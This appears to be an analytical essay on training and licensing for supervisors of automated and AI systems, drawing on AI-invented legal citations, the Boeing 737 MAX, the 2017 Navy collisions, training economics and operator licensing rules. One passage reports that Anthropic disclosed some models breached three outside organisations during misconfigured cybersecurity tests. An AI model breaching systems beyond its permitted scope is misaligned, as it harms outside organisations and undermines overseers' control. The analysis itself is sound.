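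The lawyer who did the research said he had not realised that ChatGPT could make up cases. If so, he lacked knowledge of the system that someone could have taught him in five minutes. He already knew how to look up a decision, so with that knowledge he would probably have checked the cases before the first filing. Poor training is therefore a fair explanation for that filing.

Poor training does little to explain what the lawyer and his colleague did next. The airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find the cases, and the judge ordered copies. The two men filed texts that ChatGPT had generated and stood by them for weeks. By then they had the warning that training would have given them, but it did not change what they did. The judge based the sanction largely on this later conduct. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, and he did not order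 more education because the firm had already arranged some.

The colleague who signed didn't check the cases, and he needed no knowledge of AI to do so. He would also have filed cases that a junior had invented.

Ignorance has become harder to claim as court cases involving material invented by AI have multiplied. The researcher Damien Charlotin, who keeps a public database of court decisions about such material, had recorded more than 500 by November 2025, from many countries. The database includes only cases in which a judge or an opponent noticed the problem. Many involve people representing themselves, who may never have learned how to look up a precedent, so lack of competence explains their errors much better than it explains those of lawyers. Nobody knows how many filings rely on AI, so the count cannot be used to tell whether such filings are becoming more likely to contain invented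 material.

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, in July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from a case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar after one of them added unchecked ChatGPT citations to two motions. She observed that fines and embarrassment had evidently not deterred others. The lawyers' firm had warned them about the risk and had a policy requiring approval and verification, so more training on invented cases would have repeated what they had already been told. The judge did not punish the firm.

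Senior English judges came to a similar view in *Ayinde v Haringey* in June 2025. Lawyers in two cases had cited non-existent authorities to the court. The judges reviewed the guidance that professional bodies had published and concluded that guidance alone was not enough, and that leaders of the profession had to make sure lawyers followed it.

For most qualified lawyers, then, the more likely fault is a failure to check citations. A law firm can address this by refusing to file any document until someone other than its author has opened every case it cites. Training matters more when the cited case exists but does not support the argument, because looking it up is not enough to catch the error.

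### The misconfigured tests of 2026

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had breached three outside organisations during tests of the models' cybersecurity skills. According to the Anadolu Agency, a news service, the tests dated back to April and were misconfigured. A misconfigured test does not by itself show that the operators who set it up were badly trained.

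The disclosed facts don't support blaming poor training for the misconfigured test. "Misconfigured" describes the state of the test but doesn't explain how it got that way. At Three Mile Island, a worker left valves closed after a routine check, and nothing in the control room showed their position. A lapse by a competent person, a missing indicator, or pressure from managers to save time could explain the wrong setting there, and any of these could also explain one in a test of an AI model.

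The press accounts of the disclosure do not provide the evidence needed for a finding about staff competence. To apply the first part of the test, an investigator would have to know who configured the model tests, what they understood about the models' intended limits, and whether they could set up a model test correctly when asked. If experienced colleagues made the same mistake with the same tools, the tools' design would better explain it.

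The second part depends on whether anyone knew enough to teach. A company can train staff to verify a known type of setting, but not to guard against behaviour that nobody has foreseen. Boeing, by contrast, knew about the 737 MAX's automatic trim system but left it out of pilots' manuals. For the third part, the investigator would have to ask whether a correctly trained person would have caught the error before the models acted on it, and whether a technical barrier would have stopped the models whatever the person did.

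The breaches show that the safeguards around these tests failed, which is reason enough to improve them before running more tests. Anthropic can add an independent check of each test's configuration without first settling whether its staff lacked competence, but it would have to settle that before treating a new training course as the remedy.

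## Why organisations cut training

Boeing spent years making sure that 737 MAX pilots would not need simulator training, then recommended it after two of the aircraft had crashed. Many organisations likewise decline to pay for training until they have had an accident. Declining can look sensible at the time, because the cost of training appears in this year's budget, while nobody can point to an accident that training prevented.

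### A certain cost and an invisible benefit

Suppose training costs a company $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected saving is

0.005 × $500 million = $2.5 million

The training is therefore worth half a million dollars a year more than it costs. A manager who cancels it immediately starts saving $2 million a year. Over ten years she saves $20 million, and the chance of no accident is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent if she had kept the training. If she expects to change jobs after three years, she saves $6 million and adds only 1.5 percentage points to the chance of an accident while she is in charge.

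The harm would be easier to see across an industry. A hundred such companies should expect about ten accidents in ten years without the training and five with it. But someone would still have to collect the records and work out which companies trained their staff properly.

The benefit is also much harder to estimate than the cost. If the training cut the chance of an accident only to 0.7 per cent, it would save $1.5 million a year and wouldn't be worth $2 million. Few employers have the evidence to tell these two cases apart, so the person defending the training budget has to justify a known cost with a guess about the benefit.

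### Trained people can leave

In the 1960s the American economist Gary Becker distinguished general from specific training. General training, such as teaching a lawyer to check an AI system's citations, makes a worker more productive at many employers. Specific training, such as teaching an operator the quirks of one plant's control room, is useful only to the employer that provides it.

If employers compete freely for staff, a worker whose general training adds $10,000 a year to her output can get $10,000 more from a rival. Her employer must match the offer or lose her, and gains nothing from the training either way. Becker concluded that workers pay for general training themselves, usually by accepting low wages while they learn. Employers have a reason to share the cost of specific training, because rivals will not pay extra for it.

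Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke pointed out in the late 1990s that employers sometimes pay for general skills. German firms, for example, paid part of the cost of apprenticeships that taught skills other firms could use. Acemoglu and Pischke attribute this to rivals being unable to tell easily how good a worker is, and to changing jobs being costly. If training adds $10,000 to a worker's yearly output but only $6,000 to her best outside offer, her employer gains $4,000 for every year she stays, which would pay for a $16,000 course over four years.

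They found some support for this in the wages of German apprentices. Those who left their firm for military service, a reason that had little to do with their ability, later earned more than those who stayed. This makes sense if firms keep their best workers and pay them less than they are worth. An employer still has too little reason to train, because later employers get part of the benefit. A recognised certificate could even weaken its incentive, because rivals could more easily see what the worker can do.

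Skill with a widely used chatbot is mostly general, while knowing how one hospital handles errors from its scan tool is more specific. Becker's theory therefore predicts that employers will be least willing to pay for broad AI literacy. Good data on what they spend are scarce. *Training* magazine estimated that American employers spent about $98 billion on training of all kinds in 2024, down from about $102 billion in 2023, but gave no total for AI. In a 2025 survey of more than 10,000 workers by the consultancy BCG, only 36 per cent thought their AI training was sufficient. This result fits the theory, but workers' opinions are a poor measure of spending and an even poorer measure of competence.

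### Losses that fall on other people

The $2 million course was worth buying for a company that bears the whole $500 million loss, because its expected saving is $2.5 million a year. If the company bears only half the loss, its expected saving falls to $1.25 million, and it gains $750,000 a year by cancelling the course. Society as a whole loses $500,000 a year when it does. The company would keep the training only if it bore at least 80 per cent of the loss, the share at which its expected saving equals the cost of the course.

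Companies do not always pay for all the harm they cause, which weakens their incentive to train staff. Victims may never learn what caused their injury, or courts may award them less than they lost. A company worth $250 million also cannot pay $500 million, however strict the law is. Insurers could restore the incentive by charging more to companies that do not train staff, but they would have to tell useful training from mere attendance.

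With AI systems, the person harmed is often outside the organisation that decides on training. A patient suffers if a radiologist misses a bleed, and a rejected applicant suffers if nobody notices that transcription errors lowered her score. The applicant may never find out, in which case the employer bears none of the loss.

### Automation as a way to save on training

Organisations often buy automation to save labour, which gives them a reason to underestimate the training it needs. If an AI tool costs $1 million a year and saves $2.5 million in wages, spending $600,000 a year on training its supervisors cuts the net saving from $1.5 million to $900,000. The manager proposing the purchase would rather leave out the training cost, and the vendor also prefers to describe the tool as easy to use.

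As Bainbridge feared, omitting training may do little harm until the staff who once did the work by hand retire. The manager who signed the contract may also have retired by then.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A new version of an airliner is cheaper for airlines if pilots of the previous version can fly it with little extra training. Boeing wanted those pilots to need at most 16 hours of training for the 737 MAX, with no simulator sessions. The fullest official account of this decision is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation. It is openly critical of Boeing but draws on the company's own emails and test records. The MAX's chief project engineer told the investigators that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

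Boeing also had a contractual reason to avoid additional pilot training. In December 2011 it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new versions interchangeably. It would also reimburse direct training costs beyond ten hours if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, required longer training or a simulator. According to CBS News, Boeing could have lost up to $400 million under the contract.

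Boeing's aim of avoiding simulator training also influenced the aircraft's design. Boeing left out a synthetic airspeed indicator partly because it might have led to a requirement for simulator training. This type of indicator calculates speed from other measurements and can reveal a faulty sensor. It could have helped the crew of Air France 447.

Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test and continued to assume that pilots would respond quickly.

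Airline pilots did not learn that MCAS existed. AirInsight, an aviation news site, quotes the committee's finding that Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the crew manual hours after a redesign of the software won approval. The FAA agreed. Boeing also discovered in 2017 that an alert for disagreement between the aircraft's two angle sensors worked only if the airline had bought an optional display. About 200 of the roughly 250 aircraft delivered by November 2018 lacked a working alert. Boeing postponed the repair, and the manual it supplied to Lion Air in August 2018 still described the alert as working.

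In July 2014, Boeing publicly claimed that pilots of the 737 MAX would need no simulator training, two years before the FAA made a provisional decision. In 2015, FAA staff thought that several systems on the MAX, not including MCAS, would require simulator training. The FAA eventually accepted a computer course that it estimated would take about two hours. Boeing's chief technical pilot talked one airline out of requiring simulator sessions and boasted that his efforts had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$". In 2022, a jury acquitted him of fraud charges connected with the aircraft.

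On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the motor that was pushing the nose down, and they landed safely. The next day the same aircraft, with a different crew, crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing then sent pilots a bulletin about the fault. In March 2019 MCAS activated wrongly on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157 people.

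Practising this fault in a simulator would plausibly have helped both crews, because an effective response existed and only required flipping a switch. Written information was evidently not enough for the second crew. But MCAS should not have depended on one sensor, and even good training would not have fixed that flaw.

Boeing lost heavily too, so this was not simply a company leaving others to bear the loss. By January 2020 it put the cost of the MAX crashes and grounding at more than $18 billion. If the training goal was worth $400 million, it made financial sense only if it raised the chance of such a disaster by less than about 2 percentage points (400 ÷ 18,000). Other airlines' contracts would raise that threshold, but the comparison suggests that Boeing badly underestimated the risk, as well as ignoring some of the harm to others. Boeing also had a test result that should have made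 it reconsider.

### The US Navy collisions of 2017

In 2003 the US Navy replaced its classroom course for new ship's officers with computer discs. The officers were supposed to study the discs at sea, between their other duties, while senior officers on board taught them the rest. The change saved money and got new officers to their ships sooner. The Navy had restored some classroom teaching by 2012.

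Ships based in Japan also had little time for practice. In September 2017 the US Government Accountability Office testified that 37 per cent of the warfare certifications held by the crews of cruisers and destroyers based there had expired by June, more than five times the share it had found in 2015. Over two-thirds of the expired certifications were at least five months out of date. An expired certification does not necessarily mean that a crew had lost the skill.

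Two destroyers from this group had fatal collisions in 2017. On 17 June the USS Fitzgerald hit a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. The Navy found that the bridge team had failed at basic watchkeeping. On 21 August the USS John S. McCain and the tanker Alnic MC collided near Singapore, and ten sailors died.

The McCain was entering one of the world's busiest waterways when the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at once. He ordered a second sailor, at a console called the lee helm, to take over the speed. While shifting that control, a sailor accidentally transferred the steering as well. The helmsman thought the steering had failed, but it was working from the other console. The crew then slowed only one of the two propellers, which helped turn the ship into the tanker's path. This all took about three minutes.

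The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found nothing wrong with the steering and propulsion machinery, according to its conclusions as reproduced in the boating magazine PassageMaker. But the crew had the steering in a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers of steering control, the shipping news site gCaptain reports. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would replace the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones.

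Training was still a serious weakness. According to the Navy's own report, quoted by gCaptain, nobody on the bridge, including the captain, was properly trained to use the control console during a steering failure. Some of the sailors on watch had come temporarily from a cruiser with different steering controls. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* gives the probable cause as the Navy's weak oversight of the ship, which led to the poor training and procedures. The Naval Safety Command also lists fatigue and the design of the bridge system among the failures.

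The discs explain less of this accident than they might seem to. They replaced a course for officers, which the enlisted sailors at the helm and lee helm would never have taken. The discs may have weakened seamanship among the officers who supervised these sailors, but the training missing on the McCain was specific to its own console. Becker's theory does not explain why the Navy failed to provide that training, since no rival employer had any use for the skill. Nor did the Navy escape the cost of the damage, which the NTSB put at over $100 million for the McCain alone. A better explanation is that the ships were short of time and, until June 2017, seemed to manage without the training.

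### Drifting towards an accident

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described this process in his 1997 paper *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as an area with three boundaries. The organisation runs out of money beyond the first, staff have more work than they can manage beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third.

Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and staff find easier ways to do things to avoid being overworked. Both tend to bring the work closer to an accident. People notice quickly when they save money or effort, but they usually get no signal that an accident has become more likely. Complex systems also have several layers of protection, so weakening one has no visible effect while the others hold, but if the others weaken too, an ordinary mistake can cause a disaster.

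On the Navy's ships in Japan, postponing an exercise freed time for a mission, and each safe return made it easier to justify postponing the next one. Sailors could manage the McCain's steering from day to day without knowing how to handle a steering failure. A captain who insisted on stopping for training would have had to explain a missed mission, without being able to show that the training had prevented a collision.

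Rasmussen's account is hard to test after an accident, because investigators who look for earlier shortcuts nearly always find some. It is more useful as a prediction that measures such as expired certifications will get worse before any accident occurs, as they did in Japan between 2015 and 2017. The account fits Boeing less well, because avoiding simulator training was a deliberate aim from the start of the MAX programme rather than the result of many small shortcuts.

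Safety campaigns can counter the constant pressure on costs and workload, but Rasmussen doubted that they could do so for long. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. An employer could do this for supervisors of an AI system by publishing how many planted errors they catch each month alongside how many outputs they process. A manager who raised the quota would then see how the change affected error detection.

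### Who will train the next supervisors?

Training also depends on a supply of junior jobs. A law firm can afford to teach a new lawyer because clients pay for the routine work she does while learning. The economist Luis Garicano notes in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that a firm could bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. That income helped firms get round Becker's problem by letting them recover the cost of training before a rival could hire the lawyer away. If an AI system reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income and its main reason to train her.

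Garicano and Rayo (2025) model this argument mathematically in *Training in the Age of AI*. AI raises the level of skill a junior needs to be useful to the firm, but it can also make a fully trained person more productive. The effect on training depends on the ratio between the output of a fully trained person and that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, training becomes shorter, and further advances in AI could make it collapse.

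A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose a junior has no savings to pay for training. She works for the firm without pay (ignoring her living costs), and can leave at any time to earn whatever she is able to produce. Let Y be the yearly output of a fully trained person, T the length of training in years, and r the yearly rate at which both sides discount future income. To stop her leaving while getting as much work from her as possible, the firm teaches her just fast enough that her output after t years is

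x(t) = Y·e^(−r(T − t))

Adding up her output during training, discounted to the start, gives the value of the arrangement to the firm:

V = T·Y·e^(−rT)

This is largest when T = 1/r. The firm then has to teach the junior enough at the outset to produce Y/e. If AI can already produce more than Y/e, her training has to begin at a higher level, so the firm has less left to teach her in return for her work. The table uses invented figures for a law firm, with r at 20 per cent.

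| Output a novice needs to outperform AI | Output when fully trained | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $600,000 | 4 | 5 years | $1.10 million |
| $300,000 | $600,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | $1.04 million |
| $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 | 11 months | $0.46 million |
| $300,000 | $900,000 | 3 | 5 years | $1.66 million |

In this version, the firm's loss grows gradually as the ratio falls below e. The firm loses only 6 per cent of the value at a ratio of 2, but at 1.2 it loses 59 per cent, and the remainder may not cover the time senior lawyers spend teaching. In the last row, training becomes more valuable because AI has helped the trained lawyer more than it has replaced the novice. Rayo describes these two effects as a race in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

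The model covers one expert and one novice. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) extends the question to a whole economy, where technology also changes which novices learn from which experts. Neither model can show that training is collapsing, and an employer would struggle to measure the crucial ratio.

Payroll data provide some evidence that junior jobs are becoming scarcer. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the American company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had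 been 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

Employers were hiring fewer young people for these jobs but not dismissing more of them. The fall was greatest in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Both findings fit Garicano and Rayo's account, but AI may not be the cause.

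Rising interest rates look like a weak explanation, though Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed them. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations, and the gap kept growing after rates peaked. However, the sensitivity measure mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

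Education is a more serious alternative explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. Perhaps the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, or demand for them fell for some other reason. But AI may also be especially good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect of AI itself.

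Another study attributes much of the pattern to remote work, which may make employers less willing to hire beginners, but the Stanford researchers found that accounting for remote work made little difference in their data. Some of the decline also reversed a pandemic boom in exposed jobs. The researchers calculate that the most exposed occupations fell by about 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed from their 2020 peak, and that 13 of those points undid the boom.

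From 2022 to 2024 the gap was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll records but 2.2 points in a large government survey, and the margin of error on the survey figure includes zero. The payroll sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records, and ruled out average effects of more than 2 per cent from chatbots on earnings or hours. However, their data end in 2024, and an average over all workers could hide a fall in the hiring of beginners. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

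There is fairly good evidence that young people are losing ground in jobs exposed to AI, at least in large American firms. The evidence that AI is the main reason is weaker, and none of these studies measured whether employers now train fewer future experts. Experiments show that learners can fail to acquire a skill when AI does the work, but people who aren't hired can't learn on the job in the first place.

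If junior work no longer covers the cost of training, the money has to come from elsewhere. Garicano points to Singapore, which refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs when firms provide eligible certified training. Competing firms could also share the cost. Rayo suggests that trainees could agree to work for lower pay after qualifying, though this shifts the cost onto them. Both economists want universities to produce graduates who are immediately more useful than AI alone. That would help with the table's first column, but it assumes that universities can teach judgement that lawyers used to develop through years of routine work.

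### When cutting training is the right decision

Some training is a waste of money, and cutting it may harm nobody. Traci Sitzmann and colleagues combined 96 studies in 2006 and found that online courses taught factual knowledge slightly better than classroom courses, and practical skills about equally well. When both used the same teaching methods, they were equally effective. The Navy's decision to put lessons on discs was therefore defensible in itself, but it was risky to give officers little time to study and rely on busy colleagues to teach them the rest.

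A better design can also make training unnecessary. Suppose the company in the first example can install an automatic safeguard for $1 million a year, which cuts the chance of the $500 million accident from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The safeguard saves $3 million a year. If training would still halve the remaining risk, it now saves only

0.002 × $500 million = $1 million

At $2 million a year, the training is no longer worth its cost, even to society as a whole. The company should cancel the course, but only after installing the safeguard and testing that it works.

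Even Boeing's aim was partly defensible. Simulator time is limited, and an airline that uses it on trivial differences between two aircraft has less for engine failures and stalls. If the MAX had flown like its predecessor, a two-hour course might have been enough. Boeing's mistake was to make that conclusion a commercial goal before it had the evidence, and then to disregard evidence against it.

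An employer can check whether a cut is safe by measuring competence, since accidents are too rare to provide an answer in time. For example, a hospital could shorten its course on the scan tool for half of its new radiologists, chosen at random, and compare how many planted errors the two groups catch six months later. If the results are close enough to rule out a harmful difference, the hospital can shorten the course for everyone. If those on the shorter course catch 60 per cent of errors and the others 80 per cent, the hospital can see how much competence it would lose before a patient is harmed.

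## What sectors with licensed operators require

Pilots and reactor operators need a licence, which is permission from a public authority to do a job that is illegal without it. The authority sets the minimum training and, unlike an employer, saves no money by setting it too low. Airlines and nuclear plants are under the same pressure to save on training as other employers, but they cannot cut most of it because their pilots and operators would lose the right to work.

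### The parts of a licensing system

Candidates must first meet entry conditions, such as a minimum age, a medical examination or a number of hours' experience. These are easy to check but give little indication of how well someone will do the job. Candidates then train on the particular system, such as an aircraft or plant, because a general qualification does not cover its peculiarities, and take a practical test.

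Operators are retrained and retested regularly because skills fade. Many licensing systems also require a minimum amount of recent practice, which is easy to count but shows only that the person was at work. Requiring approved instructors and examiners makes it harder for an employer to pass its own staff just to fill a shortage. The authority must also be able to withdraw the licence, because otherwise it cannot enforce the other requirements.

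The table shows how two mature systems handle these parts. The pilot's column is based on the European Union's aircrew regulation (No 1178/2011) and air operations regulation (No 965/2012). The reactor operator's column is based on Part 55 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations and the examination standards of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issues the licences.

| | Airline pilot, European Union | Reactor operator, United States |
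|---|---|---|
| Entry conditions | Commercial licence, instrument rating, medical certificate | Medical examination, plant experience |
| Training on the system | Course for the aircraft model | Course for the particular plant |
| First test | Flight test, usually in a simulator, with a pass in every section | Written examination with a pass mark of 80%, and an operating test |
| Recurrent tests | Licence check every year; airline's own check every six months | Operating test every year; written examination at least every two years |
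| Recent practice | Three take-offs, approaches and landings in 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter |
| Examiners | Hold their own certificates, which expire | NRC staff for the first operating test; plant staff afterwards, under NRC inspection |
| Loss of the right to work | The rating lapses without a passed check; the authority can suspend or revoke it | The licence lasts six years; the NRC can suspend or revoke it |

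An American reactor operator who works too few shifts keeps the licence but may not use it. Before returning to duty, the operator must spend at least 40 hours on shift under the direction of a licensed colleague. A hospital could apply a similar rule to a radiologist who has not used the AI scan tool for a year.

### Airline pilots

A pilot's licence does not by itself entitle anyone to fly an airliner. The pilot also needs a type rating, which covers one model or a family of closely related ones. (Boeing could promise airlines a 737 MAX without simulator training only if the aircraft stayed within the existing 737 rating.)

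In the European test for a type rating, the candidate generally has to stay within 100 feet of the required height and, with all engines running, within 5 knots of the required speed and 5 degrees of the required heading. The examiner can allow for turbulence. A candidate who fails one section repeats that section, or the whole test if they fail more than one. Examiners have no comparable, generally accepted limits for testing supervisors of AI systems.

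If the engine always fails at the same point in a periodic check, pilots learn the routine rather than how to handle an unexpected failure. Casner and colleagues exposed this weakness by surprising pilots with familiar emergencies. European airlines are now allowed to replace the fixed checks with "evidence-based training", a three-year programme of simulator sessions based on data from accidents and ordinary flights. Instructors grade general competences, such as managing workload and flying by hand, across varied events.

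The rule on recent practice is weaker still. It requires only three landings in 90 days, and a pilot can meet that requirement while the autopilot flies nearly all of every trip. It also doesn't require practice in navigating without the usual displays, one of the mental skills pilots struggled with in Casner's 2014 study.

Aviation authorities have mostly used guidance to maintain pilots' manual flying skills. In 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions. The alert set no number of hours, so an inspector cannot tell whether an airline has done enough. Since March 2019, however, the FAA has required US airlines to give pilots simulator practice in two skills that the crew of Air France 447 needed: recovering from a full stall and flying by hand with unreliable airspeed.

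The 2019 requirement comes from a law that Congress passed after an airliner stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, killing 50 people. The captain had responded to the stall warning by pulling the nose up, an error that practice in stalls addresses. The law also raised the usual minimum experience for new airline copilots from 250 flying hours to 1,500, which did not address that error, since both pilots already had more than 1,500 hours. European airlines can still hire copilots with about 200 hours, and I know of no good evidence that this makes them less safe.

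There is decent evidence for teaching with simulators. Robert Hays and colleagues combined 26 experiments in 1992, mostly on military pilots, and more than 90 per cent of the comparisons favoured training in both a simulator and an aircraft over training in an aircraft alone. There is much less evidence for particular intervals between checks. No authority has stopped checking a random half of its airline pilots to compare them with the rest, so nobody knows whether a check every nine months would work as well as one every six.

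### Reactor operators after Three Mile Island

The operators at Three Mile Island who shut off the emergency pumps in 1979 all held licences. The presidential commission found that the plant's training met the NRC's standard and that its candidates scored above the national average in the licensing examinations. The system included training, examinations and simulator practice, but it tested the wrong things, and the simulator could not reproduce the accident the operators faced.

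The same failure had occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same type of valve stuck open and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but nobody passed the warning on to Three Mile Island. A licensing examination can cover a known failure only if someone tells the people who write it.

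The reforms dealt with both problems. The NRC raised the pass mark in the written examination from 70 to 80 per cent and later required plants to have access to suitable simulators. Plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first working out the cause. They also put an engineer on each shift to advise the operators. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, shares reports of incidents and runs the accreditation of training programmes. The industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, which gives a plant's owner a financial reason to provide good training before any accident happens.

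Performance improved afterwards. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s. But plants also improved their equipment and maintenance over this period, and the reforms applied to every plant, so the shutdown record isn't enough to determine how much of the gain came from licensing. I think training deserves some of the credit, because the commission had found specific gaps in it and the reforms closed several.

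In October 2024 the NRC proposed that staff at certain new reactors, which would stay safe without human action, could work under a general licence instead of individual ones. This ties the strictness of the licence to how much safety depends on the operator, which seems a sensible principle for AI systems too. The intervals in the table may also change, because a presidential order of May 2025 requires the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale by November 2026.

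### Germany's technical supervisors

Newer licensing systems for remote operation tend to copy the entry conditions but omit some of the testing. Section 14 of the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), last amended in May 2026, requires the technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle to have a degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering. The supervisor must also complete the manufacturer's course, hold a driving licence for the vehicle's class and have a good enough record, which excludes anyone with more than three penalty points.

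The supervisor may delegate work to helpers, who need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade but no degree. The manufacturer must retrain them at least once a year, including on any major changes to the vehicle. The course ends with a practical test on simulated malfunctions. Section 14 doesn't require a yearly test for the supervisor, who has the most responsibility, so there is less proof that the supervisor's skills are up to date.

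The helpers' test is better than anything in Germany's rules for remote drivers, which only require them to take part in training. But the test comes from the vehicle's manufacturer, which may not want many of its customers' staff to fail.

Neither supervisors nor helpers hold a personal licence that the authority could withdraw. If the staff no longer meet the requirements, the authority must revoke the approval for the area where the vehicles operate. This gives the keeper a strong reason to employ qualified people, but one unqualified supervisor could also put a whole fleet out of service.

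The industry association Bitkom's position paper, *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), calls for a form of technical supervision that works in practice as fleets grow. In April 2026 MOTOR Ai declared that it was lobbying on a revision of the autonomous driving law and this regulation, according to the Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages' *Detailansicht des Regelungsvorhabens* (2026). The degree requirement looks like the best one to remove. Deciding whether a stopped vehicle may drive round a delivery van takes judgement about traffic, and an experienced bus controller may have more of that than a new graduate in electrical engineering.

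### Remote drivers and assistants in California and the United Kingdom

California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, and some of them take effect in stages, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules set separate requirements for remote drivers and for remote assistants, who only advise the vehicle.

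The final draft, California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text* (2026), requires remote drivers to have held a licence for three years, to have no more than one violation point, and to have had no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. The manufacturer must train and assess them on the driving system, the remote controls and when to pass a problem on. It must then certify them separately for each type of task, keep a list of who may do which tasks, and immediately remove anyone who no longer qualifies. Certification by task is a good idea because being able to back a car out of a dead end is little evidence that someone can guide it past a fire engine. But the manufacturer designs the assessment, and the section on remote drivers sets no pass mark or retest date.

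Remote assistants need the same kind of training and certification, but they can hold any valid driving licence. The DMV had planned to issue individual permits to both assistants and drivers, but it dropped the permit for assistants because they do not drive and may change jobs often (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*, 2026). High turnover seems to me a reason to check assistants more, since many of them will be new to the work at any time. But the permit would mainly have let the DMV monitor their driving records, so dropping it probably did little harm.

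Remote assistants can work from another country because the DMV accepts foreign driving licences, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the rules set no such limit for remote drivers of ordinary cars.

The same paper describes an incident that individual certificates would not have prevented. On 20 December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold, unable to reach Waymo's staff however well they were trained. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds, which is a requirement on staffing.

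Under California's old rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, and it rarely did. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV instead got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. The new rules let the DMV impose such limits without the company's agreement. An authority is more likely to use a sanction that fits the fault, and removing one remote driver is the mildest of these sanctions.

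The United Kingdom plans to license companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board, under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. In a code of practice for trials, the government asks companies to make sure their safety drivers and remote operators are competent, but the code is guidance. The Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government in 2023 to prohibit remote driving from abroad, because British police could not easily act against a driver in another country.

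### Autonomous ships, and AI in European aviation

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has adopted its first code for autonomous cargo ships. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not yet mandatory. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first-ever MASS Code* gives 1 January 2032 as the expected date for a binding version.

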